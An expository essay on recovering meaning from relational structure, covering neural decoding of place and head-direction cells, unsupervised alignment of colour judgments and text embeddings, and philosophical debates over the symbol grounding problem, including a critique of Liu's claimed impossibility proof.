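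Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats. Each rat had 70 place cells and wandered for 50 minutes around an arena with between zero and four holes. In 300 trials for each arena, the method was right nearly every time when the cells rarely fired in the wrong place, and more than half the time when 10% of their firing was at random moments. A random answer would almost never have counted as right, because the reconstructed shape needed the correct number of holes and none of a kind that a flat floor can't have. When Curto and Itskov mixed cells from different arenas, these impossible holes appeared in every trial, so the method could also be used to detect that the cells didn't come from a single arena.

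They also recovered distances. Each group of cells that fires together marks a location, and two locations are neighbours if their groups differ by one cell. The more cells the neighbours share, the closer they are. The distance between any two locations is the length of the shortest path between them through neighbouring locations. For a square box and 90 cells, the average error was 3.6% of the length of a side, or under four centimetres in a box a metre wide. But the firing does not indicate whether the box is one metre wide or two, and the distances fit a mirror image of the box just as well.

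Curto and Itskov assumed that nearly every cell fires in a single, roughly round region, that the regions are similar in size and cover the whole floor, and that any hole is larger than a region. *The importance of forgetting* describes later simulations that established how many cells the method needs, and what firing rates and region sizes it requires. A stronger assumption is that the cells respond to places at all. The same firing would fit any two-dimensional range of conditions, such as the pitch and loudness of a tone, with a hole for combinations that never occur. Curto and Itskov accept that what a stimulus is depends partly on which cells respond and where they are in the brain, as well as on how their groups are related.

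### A ring in the brain of a mouse

In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues analysed recordings of cells in the mouse thalamus whose firing depends on which way the animal's head is pointing. We can treat the firing rates of N cells at any moment as a point in a space with N dimensions, one for each cell. The points from half an hour of wandering lay close to a loop rather than in a shapeless cloud, as we should expect if the cells together represent one quantity that comes back to where it started, like a compass bearing.

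The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the loop and assumed that equal lengths along it represented equal changes in the unknown quantity. They then assigned each moment the value of the nearest point on the curve. These values closely matched the direction of the mouse's head, but only after the researchers chose a zero point and a direction of rotation. The engineer with twelve symbols in a ring needed labels to make the same two choices.

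The assumption about equal lengths could have been wrong. If north had taken up more of the loop than south, the values would have been in the right order but unevenly spaced. But in one mouse, position on the loop accounted for about 94% of the cells' tendency to vary together, while the labels, which were measured head directions, accounted for about 75%. Perhaps the mouse was sometimes mistaken about which way it was facing, or the measurements of its head direction were imprecise.

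During REM sleep, the activity stayed on essentially the same loop but drifted around it at random, so the researchers could follow a represented direction that no longer depended on the head's actual direction. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports the same kind of decoding from a ring in another brain region.

Like the engineer's ring, the loop could have represented something else, such as the time of day. Chaudhuri and colleagues knew it represented direction because earlier experiments had linked these cells to direction, and they confirmed it by measuring which way the mice were facing. They could then use the loop to work out which direction the cells represented from moment to moment.

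### The statistics of movement

Scientific American's *Cracking the Brain's Enigma Code* compares the work of the neuroscientist Eva Dyer with wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing's team used the expected frequencies of letters and words, and Dyer's team used the expected frequencies of movements. Researchers usually train a decoder on recordings of brain activity paired with recordings of the arm movements that accompanied it. Dyer's method needs only a recording of brain activity and a general record of how arms move, and the two don't have to be paired.

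Her team used recordings from the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, of three monkeys as they reached for things or pushed against a fixed object. They reduced the activity at each moment to two or three numbers, then searched for a way to rotate, stretch and shift these numbers so that their distribution matched that of typical movements. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The resulting decoder performed about as well as one trained on recordings paired with movements, and in some conditions better.

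This depends on the movements being asymmetric. If a monkey reached equally often in eight evenly spaced directions, a decoder that rotated every direction by 45 degrees would still produce the right distribution, so the distribution wouldn't reveal the error. The method also required knowing that the cells controlled the arm and how the arm usually moved.

### Matching colours without their names

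Gromov–Wasserstein alignment compares the relations within one set of things with the relations within another, so it requires no table of typical frequencies. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used it on judgments of colour. They showed people pairs of coloured circles for a quarter of a second and asked how different the two colours were, on an eight-step scale. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. This was too many for one person, so the researchers pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people. They then placed the colours as points in a space so that the distances between them fitted the ratings as well as possible.

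Two groups of people give two sets of points, and the task is to match the points across sets using only the distances within each set. Suppose the first group puts red and orange 2 units apart, orange and blue 5, and red and blue 6. The second group has three unnamed colours, with x and z 2 units apart, x and y 5, and y and z 6. To score a proposed matching, we compare the distance between each pair of colours in the first group with the distance between their partners in the second, square the differences, and add them up. The best matching has the lowest total. If x is orange, y is blue and z is red, every distance agrees and the total is 0. If we swap red and orange, two distances are off by 1 and the total is 2. If we instead swap red and blue, two distances are off by 3 and the total is 18.

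We could check all six matchings of three colours, but 93 colours have about 10¹⁴⁴. The method therefore allows a colour to match several others in part. Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j in the first group, D′(k, l) the distance between k and l in the second, and Γ(i, k) the share of colour i that goes to colour k. Every colour has the same total to give or receive. We look for the shares that minimise

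Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l),

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. A term in this sum is large if i goes mostly to k and j goes mostly to l, although the distance between i and j is very different from the distance between k and l.

Shares can change gradually, so a computer can start from a guess and keep improving it. The search may get stuck at a poor matching that no small change improves, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times from different starting points, varying the strength of an extra term that encouraged the shares to spread out. They kept the result with the lowest mismatch and looked at the colour names only afterwards. They counted a match as correct if a colour's largest share went to the same colour in the other group, and also checked whether the right colour was among the three or five largest shares. They repeated the whole procedure for 20 random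 pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Right colour first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical colour vision, both groups | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind, both groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One typical, one colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The relations among the colours were therefore enough to narrow most of them down to a few candidates. The colour-blind participants, most of whom probably had trouble with reds and greens, placed those colours close together. Kawakita and colleagues think this is why these participants' structure matched that of other colour-blind people but not that of people with typical vision. The two populations did slightly different versions of the task, one with ratings from 0 to 7 and the other with ratings from −4 to 4, without zero. This probably doesn't explain the mismatch, but it makes the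 two groups harder to compare.

A failed match is also weak evidence of how different two structures are. The distances for one typical group and one colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66, which is fairly high. Simulations with correlations of about 0.7 produced everything from nearly perfect matches to matches no better than chance.

The experimenters showed both groups the same 93 colours, which ensured that a correct matching existed. If the second group had rated 93 smells instead, the method would still have produced a best matching, but the experimenters could not have used the colour names to check it.

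### Whether it is the same red

Kawakita and colleagues say that a structural match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Kawakita and three of these colleagues had already applied the method to the language model GPT-4 in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024). GPT-4's similarity judgments could be aligned with those of people with typical colour vision, while colour-blind people's judgments could not. The researchers do not conclude that GPT-4 sees colours.

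In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to news reports that treated the colour experiment as evidence that people share the same experiences. He recalls a thought experiment, a version of which appears in Locke, about two people with inverted colour experiences. A tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to the other, but both call the tomato red. Allen argues that someone who saw red differently would see every other colour differently too, and that the two people's experiences could still have the same structure.

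The experiment counts against some inversions but not others. If a person had the usual experiences but with red and green exchanged, the distances between colours would probably be different, because the structure is asymmetrical, and we could then detect the exchange. But if a person had completely different experiences with the same relations among them, their judgments would be the same as everyone else's. Allen is right that no comparison of structures could rule this out.

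The result also compares only groups, so averaging could hide a few people with inverted experiences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. According to a press release from the University of Tokyo, they plan to try matching individuals next.

### Words in two languages, and words and pictures

In 2017, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues aligned the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers by which a neural network encodes words or other items. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers took embeddings from separate bodies of text in the two languages and looked for a rotation that would line up one set with the other. They trained a network, called a discriminator, to tell apart rotated English embeddings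 and real Spanish ones, for example, and adjusted the rotation until the discriminator no longer could. They then refined the rotation using the word pairs that seemed to match best.

For languages as similar as English and Spanish, the method found about as many correct translations as methods trained on a list of word pairs. It found far fewer for English and Chinese. In 2018, Anders Søgaard and colleagues reported that it could also fail when the texts in the two languages were about different subjects. So the method seems to need two communities that talk about similar things in similar proportions, and much more text than the few surviving tablets of Linear A provide.

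In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love asked whether words could be matched with pictures in this way. They compared how words occur together in text with how objects occur together in photographs. They could then measure how well the two sets of similarities agreed under any pairing of words with objects. The agreement tended to be stronger when more of the matches were correct, which suggests that a child could use structure as a clue to which word goes with which thing. But recognising a good pairing is much easier than finding one among all the possibilities. Roads and Love had also chosen concepts that appeared in both the text and the pictures.

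### Whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis to explain such matches. Under this hypothesis, neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images, because all their data comes from the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a cat and a sentence about it correspond to two shadows of the same animal.

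Huh and colleagues tested this with images and their captions. They gave the images to one network and the captions to another, and found the k nearest neighbours of each item i in both. If A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours, their score for n items is

m = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

which is the average fraction of neighbours that the two networks share. Better language models had higher scores with vision models, although the scores stayed far below 1. To calculate the score, one has to know which caption belongs to which image. It therefore shows how much structure the networks share, but not whether anyone could use that structure to find the captions. As the colour-blind groups showed, two structures can have a good deal in common and still fail to align.

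Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger but narrower version of the hypothesis. They conjectured that networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective converge so closely that one can learn to translate between them without any matched pairs. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings of whole passages of text. They trained each translator on a million passages embedded by one network and a million other passages embedded by the second.

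The translator converts embeddings from both networks into a shared space, and from there into the space of either network. The researchers trained it to meet four requirements. Discriminators should not be able to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. An embedding should be unchanged after conversion to the shared space and back, and also after conversion to the other network's space and back. Translation should preserve the relations between embeddings. Training is unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

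The researchers tested the vec2vec translators on batches of 8,192 new passages. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the nearest real embedding in the other network was of the same passage, which would happen by chance once in 8,192 tries. They tested 20 translations between five networks. In 14 of them, comparing the embeddings without translation was useless, while vec2vec found the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time. The other six are not evidence for the method, because the embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. Those six were between three networks that all started from an earlier network called BERT.

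Jha and colleagues also tried established methods, including Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, and made the task easier for them by providing the set of embeddings that contained the right answers. In the 14 harder cases, even the best of these methods matched almost nothing correctly. So the success with 93 colours doesn't show that a single table of distances is enough to match thousands of passages of text.

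The translators were trained on search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Most did nearly as well on tweets but much worse on medical records. One translator's accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, and on average it ranked the correct record about 1,414th out of 8,192. A random order would put the record around 4,096th, so the translator did far better than chance, but it would be little use for identifying which patient a record is about.

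The experimenters could get from embeddings to content because they knew that the hidden passages were in English and could run any text they liked through the second network. For instance, after translating the embedding of a medical record, they could compare it with the second network's embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who stole a database of embeddings could use this method to learn sensitive things about the original documents. But the thief would also be relying on a network whose inputs were in a language the thief already understood.

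The results are good evidence that networks trained on text share a lot of structure. They don't show that this structure comes from the world, because networks that learn from English by similar methods might converge on the patterns of English. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) approaches the same task with linear transformations, which can turn and stretch a space but not bend it.

Comparing networks that learn from different kinds of data would be a better test of Huh's explanation. Maniparambil (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly*, searched for the pairing of images and captions that best matched the similarities between images in a vision network to the similarities between captions in a language network. The search started from some correct pairs, so it was not entirely free of labels.

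### Measuring ambiguity

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) measures how far the relations inside a network determine what its units stand for. The motive is the view that a conscious experience doesn't depend on how anyone outside interprets it. If a brain state is the experience of seeing a red square, Lässig argues, it can't equally be the experience of seeing a green triangle. A string of bits, by contrast, can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on which program opens it.

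This argument draws on narrow representationalism, which the philosopher David Chalmers has discussed. On this view, the state of the brain alone determines what a conscious state represents, and what it represents determines what the experience is like. Two physically identical brains must therefore have the same experiences. The view is controversial, and Lässig claims only that if it is true, conscious brain states must represent their contents unambiguously. The view is also compatible with Block's example of the two teenagers, whose thoughts are about different singers although their experiences could be the same.

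Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. The ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if a unit could stand for any of the ten digits with equal probability, and zero if only one digit is possible.

The experiment used small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one for each digit, and every output unit had 50 connections from the layer below. Some networks were untrained, some had standard training, and some were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

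Lässig measured how similar each output unit's connections were to those of every other unit, which gave a ten-by-ten table, and then shuffled the units. To work out which unit stood for which digit, Lässig averaged the tables of five reference networks whose units were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, a computer tried all 3,628,800 orders and chose the one that made the test network's table most like the averaged table.

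This method correctly identified every unit in the dropout networks, 38% of units in the networks with standard training, and 12% in untrained networks, where chance would give 10%. The two kinds of trained network were about equally good at recognising digits. When Lässig used only two units from each dropout network, the method did no better than chance, because the first unit is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as the number of units increased to ten.

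To turn these results into a measure of ambiguity, Lässig calculates

1 − H(I|R, C) / H_max,

where H_max is the 3.32 bits for ten equally likely digits. C is the context, which includes the fact that the network classifies digits. An accuracy of 38% means that at most 2.92 bits of uncertainty remain, so the connections have removed at least 12% of it. For the dropout networks, the score is 1, or no ambiguity at all. Ten test networks are too few to establish that the ambiguity is exactly zero, but the result is still striking.

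Lässig also trained a separate network, using labelled examples from other networks, to predict how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its predictions explained 84% of the variation in distance for networks with standard training and about 70% for dropout networks. The test only covers distance from the centre, although Lässig describes it as decoding spatial position. A pixel at the top of the image and one at the left edge can be equally far from the centre, so the test doesn't show whether the connections could be used to distinguish an image from a rotated or mirrored one.

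One objection is that the labels come from outside, through the reference networks. Lässig replies that the method discovers a pattern already in the network, whereas a picture format imposes one on a string of bits. Lässig is right that the pattern is in the network, but it doesn't include the label "seven". The method can attach that label to a unit only because someone knew which units stood for seven in five other networks. In another test, a trained decoder could tell networks for digits from networks for pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy if the networks had been trained with dropout. Lässig takes this as a sign that a decoder with enough experience of different networks could infer the context too. Perhaps it could, but it would be choosing among subjects it had already seen in labelled networks.

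A more serious problem is that the test measures how much a network resembles other networks. Suppose standard training gave each network a different pattern of relations, none of them symmetric. The reference table would be useless, and the test would classify every network as ambiguous despite the lack of symmetry. Lässig finds that networks are easier to decode when they resemble each other more. But on narrow representationalism, what a brain represents depends on that brain alone, so someone whose brain had developed in a unique way could still have definite experiences.

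The difference between standard training and dropout also makes it doubtful that the output units get their content from their relations to one another. If they did, a unit for seven would stand for seven less definitely after standard training than after dropout, even though the two networks recognise digits about equally well. More plausibly, both units stand for seven because sevens activate them and people use them to identify sevens, and dropout makes what they stand for easier to read from the connections.

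## The symbol grounding problem

The method for reading digit networks worked only because someone already knew which units stood for which digits in other networks. But people seem able to think about the number seven without an outsider supplying the label. In 1990, Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem. A symbol is grounded if it is connected to the world without relying on an outside interpreter.

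Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Suppose she looks up the word for zebra. The entry amounts to "striped horse", so she looks up "striped" and "horse", and finds more Chinese characters. Each entry leads her only to other entries, a cycle he calls a merry-go-round.

The written Chinese for zebra happens to combine the characters for "horse" and "striped", so she could guess from its form that the three words are connected, but she couldn't tell that any of them has to do with animals.

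Fodor and others replied that symbols get their meaning by being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad agreed that symbols need a connection, but thought this reply made it sound as simple as plugging a camera into a finished computer. The ability to pick out horses from everything else a camera might show is already much of what a theory of mind has to explain.

### From horses to zebras

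People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, which Harnad calls discrimination. They can also call each of them a horse, which he calls identification. People can discriminate between things they can't identify, as when a visitor to an aquarium sees that two fish differ but doesn't know what kind either is.

Harnad proposes iconic representations to explain discrimination. These are internal analogues of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. To compare two horses, the brain lays one icon over the other and registers how much they differ. This process is mechanical, so it doesn't need a viewer inside the head.

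The first step of Harnad's solution therefore relies on likeness again, but he doesn't use it to explain meaning. He says that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. The likeness only has to preserve enough detail about the object for later steps to use. Harnad thinks this likeness is a physical fact and not a matter of interpretation, because we can measure it by how far the process that produced the icon could be reversed. A sharp photograph would score higher than a blurred one, since we could recover more of the scene from it.

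Icons are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. If we laid one image over another, a white horse might match a white cow better than it matched a black horse. The system has to keep only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse them with. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation. He suggests that a neural network could learn it by trial and error, taking icons as input, producing names as output and adjusting its connections after feedback that a name was wrong.

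Some philosophers doubt that such features exist. Wittgenstein argued that games have no one thing in common, and others have said the same of everyday categories like horses. Harnad answers that our sensory input must contain such features, because we can sort things by looking at them. This ability shows that we have some basis for sorting, but not that every horse shares a feature. His proposal doesn't require a shared feature, since a network could learn to accept any of several combinations of features.

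In Harnad's view, a system that produces the name "horse" whenever it detects a horse doesn't mean anything by it, because it has only a list of labels. It also has to combine the names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, the system can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words. Someone who had seen horses and stripes, but never a zebra, could use this definition to recognise one. Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

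This is a good account of how people could use a word for something they have never met, but it is less clear that the feature detectors settle what the basic words refer to. Harnad discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example in which people first apply the word "gold" to shiny yellow metal and later discover that some of it is fool's gold. Harnad accepts that every early sample might have been fool's gold, and says that "gold" would still have been the right word for what people had been trying to pick out. But their detectors would have been responding to fool's gold. If the word still referred to gold, something besides the detectors must have made it do so, perhaps what people wanted the metal for or what they intended to do if they found they had mixed up two kinds.

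Harnad's own test is behavioural. He thinks that if a system can discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, its behaviour fixes what the symbols mean. He adds that this wouldn't guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning.

### How few words need grounding

Harnad claimed only that some words must be basic, not that "horse" is one of them. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out how few words would be enough to define all the rest in each of four English dictionaries. They drew an arrow from each word used in a definition to the word it defined, and ignored words with a mainly grammatical role, such as "not" and "of".

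A dictionary of six words can show how this works.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| animal | a horse or the like |
| horse | a big animal |
| pony | a small horse |
| Shetland | a small pony |

Someone who knew none of these words could learn nothing from the dictionary. "Big" leads to "small" and back again, and "animal" leads to "horse" and back again. If she had learned "small" and "animal" from experience, she could work out "big", then "horse", then "pony" and finally "Shetland". If she had learned only "small", she could work out "big" but would get no further, because she would need "animal" to understand "horse".

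Let U be the set of words that a person already knows. A word is definable from U if every word in its definition either belongs to U or is itself definable from U. U is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable from it. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out that this is true exactly when U contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the person knows none of the words in a circle, she can't learn any of them from definitions alone, because each definition uses another word in the circle. If she knows at least one word in every circle, the unknown words form no circles among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition that contains only words she knows. Once she learns that word, the same reasoning applies to the remaining unknown words.

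The toy dictionary has two circles, so each of its smallest grounding sets contains two words. One is "big" or "small" and the other is "animal" or "horse", which makes four possible sets.

To find such sets in a real dictionary, the researchers first removed every word that no definition used, and repeated this until they could remove no more. In the toy dictionary, "Shetland" would go first, and then "pony", which only the definition of "Shetland" had used. They call the remaining words the Kernel. The Kernel contains a Core, whose words depend only on one another, as "big" and "small" do. The Kernel's other words, "animal" and "horse" in the toy dictionary, belong to small groups called Satellites. The Core made up between 65% and 90% of the Kernel in the four dictionaries. It can't define everything else, so a smallest grounding set always includes some words from the Satellites.

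| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5% of the words or fewer could define all the others. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 familiar words. They did not quite manage this, but a few hundred words would have been enough. Nobody knows a quick general method for finding the smallest set, so even after several days of computing, the figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum.

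These figures depend on some large simplifications. The researchers used only the most common meaning of each word and treated each definition as an unordered bag of words, so "a dog that bites a man" and "a man that bites a dog" would count as the same definition. Different choices may also change the figures a good deal. In *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013) had earlier put the smallest sets at about half the Kernel, or roughly 5% of a dictionary.

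Definitions are also less informative than the method assumes. Knowing that a horse is a big animal wouldn't help anyone tell a horse from a cow. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that a person could in principle learn the rest of the dictionary from one small set of words, but that almost certainly no one does. They think people combine experience with definitions throughout their lives. People tend to learn the words in the Core young, which fits the idea that those words are grounded first. But people also use them more often, and the researchers say they can't tell which fact explains the other.

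The pattern of definitions therefore gives a rough idea of how many words must get their meaning from somewhere else. It doesn't determine which words these are, since a real dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets, and it doesn't show what any of the words mean. If we replace "big", "small", "animal", "horse" and "pony" with "hot", "cold", "drink", "coffee" and "frappé", the first five definitions in the toy dictionary are still about right. For example, a frappé is a cold coffee, and coffee is a hot drink. Someone who had learned two of the words from experience would know whether she was reading about ponies or drinks.

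### No meaning smuggled in

Harnad's network learns to identify horses with the help of feedback, and whoever gives the feedback already knows what a horse is. The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi argued in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) that relying on such feedback only moves the problem. They proposed the zero semantical commitment condition, under which a solution may not assume that a system has any meanings built in, or let anyone who already has meanings supply them from outside. The system can have other resources, such as cameras, motors and learning algorithms.

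They then reviewed eight proposed solutions and found that none met the condition. To test Harnad's solution, they imagined a machine called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If people train PERC on examples they have chosen and correct its mistakes, the category comes from them. If PERC instead looks for patterns by itself, its designers must still give it biases that favour some patterns over others, and someone has to check whether the patterns it finds make sense.

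The objection to training on chosen examples is strong, but the objection to learning without a teacher is weaker, because a person who checks PERC's output may only be finding out what its categories are. Similarly, a biologist doesn't give a cell in a frog's eye its meaning by checking which shapes set it off. A bias toward sharp edges over gradual shading would help PERC find objects, but it seems to be the kind of perceptual resource that Taddeo and Floridi allow. They would need to say when a useful bias becomes a built-in meaning.

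They also consider whether PERC could avoid general categories by using a single horse to stand for all horses, as Berkeley used a particular line to stand for every line. They reply that PERC would still need a way to decide which things that horse stood for. If the horse is white and has four legs, PERC might take it to represent white things. This is Goodman's question about which respects of likeness count, and it is a fair one. Harnad would have to answer that PERC's task makes the legs matter and not the colour, but he would then need to explain where the task comes from.

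People probably do not meet the condition. Babies are born with preferences, such as a preference for looking at faces, and adults who already speak a language tell them what things are called. So the condition may be too strict for explaining how an individual acquires meanings, although it is a sensible requirement for explaining how meaning first arose.

### Robots that name colours

Three years later, the computer scientist Luc Steels claimed in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008) that researchers had met most of this demand in practice. He agreed that programming the meanings in isn't enough. Shakey, a robot from around 1970, could obey an order to approach the big pyramid in the next room, but its designers had worked out for it what "big" and "pyramid" meant. Steels also excluded robots that learn from labelled examples, since people choose the examples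 and the words. He wanted robots to develop their own categories and their own words for them.

In his main example, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One, the speaker, picks a sample at random and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. Each category is a region of colours around a typical case, or prototype. If no category separates the chosen sample from the rest, the speaker adds a new prototype. The speaker then says its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer finds the category it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits. If the speaker picked that sample, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category, and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used, and a hearer with no category linked to the word can use the feedback to guess its meaning.

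The robots began with no categories and no words. A population of 20 settled on shared words and similar, though never identical, colour categories, and eventually succeeded in almost every game. Their categories depended on what they saw. When the researchers showed them only shades of blue, the robots learned to make fine distinctions among blues.

Nothing in the form of "wabado" shows which colour it stands for. To find out, an engineer would have to look at which samples activate the category linked to it, or watch the robots play. So the experiment supports the view that causes and use can give meaning to a form that resembles nothing. It also shows that feedback needn't come from a teacher who knows the right answer in advance, since no right answer exists before the game.

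The researchers still wrote the script of the game, chose the samples, and arranged for the robots to attend to the same table and understand pointing. The robots also never face Quine's difficulty with "gavagai", because a word in this game can only be about the colour of one of the samples. Steels can fairly say that these constraints are not meanings, but they reduce the number of possible meanings to a few, which is a large part of determining what a word means.

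A more serious shortfall is that Steels's robots don't meet his own standard. He says that the grounding problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals come to choose the meanings they find worthwhile. His example is a four-year-old called Monica's drawing of a double-decker bus, which some people mistake for a garden with someone watering plants and others for a kitchen with pots and pans. Steels thinks she drew the conductor in the middle because buying a ticket was important to her, and made the windows bigger towards the front because that was the best place to sit. His robots distinguish colours because the game requires it, and it makes no difference to a robot whether it wins.

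By Harnad's standard, a colour name is also only a label until the robots can combine it with other names. Steels mentions other experiments in which robots developed words for spatial relations and learned to indicate whose point of view they were using. But the robotics researcher Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, thinks the step from names for things to relations among symbols most needs further research.

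### Several problems with one name

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, thinks people disagree about whether the problem has been solved partly because they are trying to solve different problems. He argues that Taddeo and Floridi's solution doesn't meet their own condition that meaning must not come from outside the machine. In 2007 they proposed that a machine's first meanings are the internal states that go with its actions, as when a simple robot follows a wall because its sensors control its motors. They said the robot had no goals that would bring in outside meaning. Müller replies that without goals it can't succeed or fail, or use a symbol rightly or wrongly, so it would have no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the sun. But if it does have goals, someone or something must have given them to it, so the condition isn't met.

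Müller is right that meaning needs a standard of correctness, as the frog and its pellets showed, but building a goal into a machine doesn't necessarily build in a meaning. Müller says that plants have goals but no meanings. An engineer could make a robot seek its charger when its battery runs low without giving it any symbol for the charger, and the robot might later develop one. This would break the condition only if we read it as forbidding goals as well as meanings, which is how Müller thinks Floridi applies it to rival proposals.

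He isn't satisfied with Steels either. He argues that the robots are still computers that manipulate symbols, and that it is unclear for whom their success counts as success. He adds that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. But some models do produce what they model, since a computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums. The two sides disagree about whether meaning is more like milk or more like sums, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

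Müller lists five problems called symbol grounding and thinks only two can be solved, though not by philosophers. One is how a species could come to use meaningful symbols. The other is how to build a system with meaning out of a computer, sensors and motors. He thinks it is hopeless to look for a system that produces meaningful symbols without any goals.

Müller also distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one, as Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do, and Steels's robots are a partial answer. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, and Müller thinks it includes the conscious experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy problem.

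This is good advice for engineers, but the division leaves out the question of what makes "wabado" stand for one range of colours and not another. We can ask this without asking whether the robot feels anything, and an answer would have to do more than list what the robot can do. If Schweizer is right that the same experience could go with different referents, solving the hard problem wouldn't answer this question either.

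The symbol grounding problem can also refer to the question of what makes a physical state a symbol at all. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, separates this from the question of what gives a symbol its meaning. Searle had argued in the early 1990s that nothing is a symbol except in relation to an observer who treats it as one. Thompson disagrees, using DNA as his model. Groups of three units in DNA specify the building blocks of proteins. Biologists discovered these groups by studying how the molecules interact, and the grouping doesn't depend on an observer. If the brain had similar units, a scientist could look for its symbols before knowing what they meant, which would ease Crane's worry about telling syntax from any other pattern of causes.

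### A claimed proof of impossibility

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to prove that no closed system of symbols can ground itself, and that no fixed algorithm could do the grounding for it. The argument starts with a set S of symbols. A function D gives, for each symbol, the symbols that define it. G is a set of symbols that we suppose to be grounded already, and these have no definitions. The closure C(s) contains the symbol s, the symbols that define it, the symbols that define those, and so on. Liu then defines s as groundable exactly when

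C(s) ∩ G ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one grounded symbol turns up somewhere in the chain of definitions.

Liu calls a system purely symbolic if G is empty. No set shares a member with the empty set, so nothing in a purely symbolic system is groundable. This result is the formal counterpart of Harnad's merry-go-round, and it follows from the definitions alone.

The rest of the argument borrows from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent system of mechanical rules with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. His proof used a sentence that amounts to "this sentence can't be proved". Liu replaces it with a sentence P that amounts to "this sentence is not groundable", and tries to show that a problem follows whether or not P is groundable.

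Suppose P is groundable. Then P is false and the system can disprove it. Liu calls this a contradiction because a consistent system can't disprove a true, groundable sentence. But the definitions don't require groundable sentences to be true. "Horses are small" could consist entirely of grounded words and would still be false. P could be false without contradiction, just as "this sentence contains no English words" is.

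If P is not groundable, then P is true and the system can prove it. Liu finds it paradoxical that a system should prove a sentence that is meaningless by its own definitions. But in a purely symbolic system, every sentence is meaningless by those definitions, so proving P is no more paradoxical than proving 1 + 1 = 2. Liu concludes that such a system can't determine completely and consistently which of its sentences are groundable, but it can do so easily by classifying every sentence as not groundable.

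Liu also argues that a finite set of grounded symbols isn't enough, because there will always be a sentence that the system can prove but can't ground. The proof again assumes that a groundable sentence can't be false, so the result is unproved. The toy dictionary suggests why it is also wrong. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues require someone to know every word in a definition, while Liu requires only one grounded symbol in the whole chain. If we ground just "small", all six words count as groundable for Liu, although nobody could learn what a horse is that way. If every symbol in a larger system led back to a grounded one like this, every sentence would be groundable, so the sentence that Liu describes couldn't exist.

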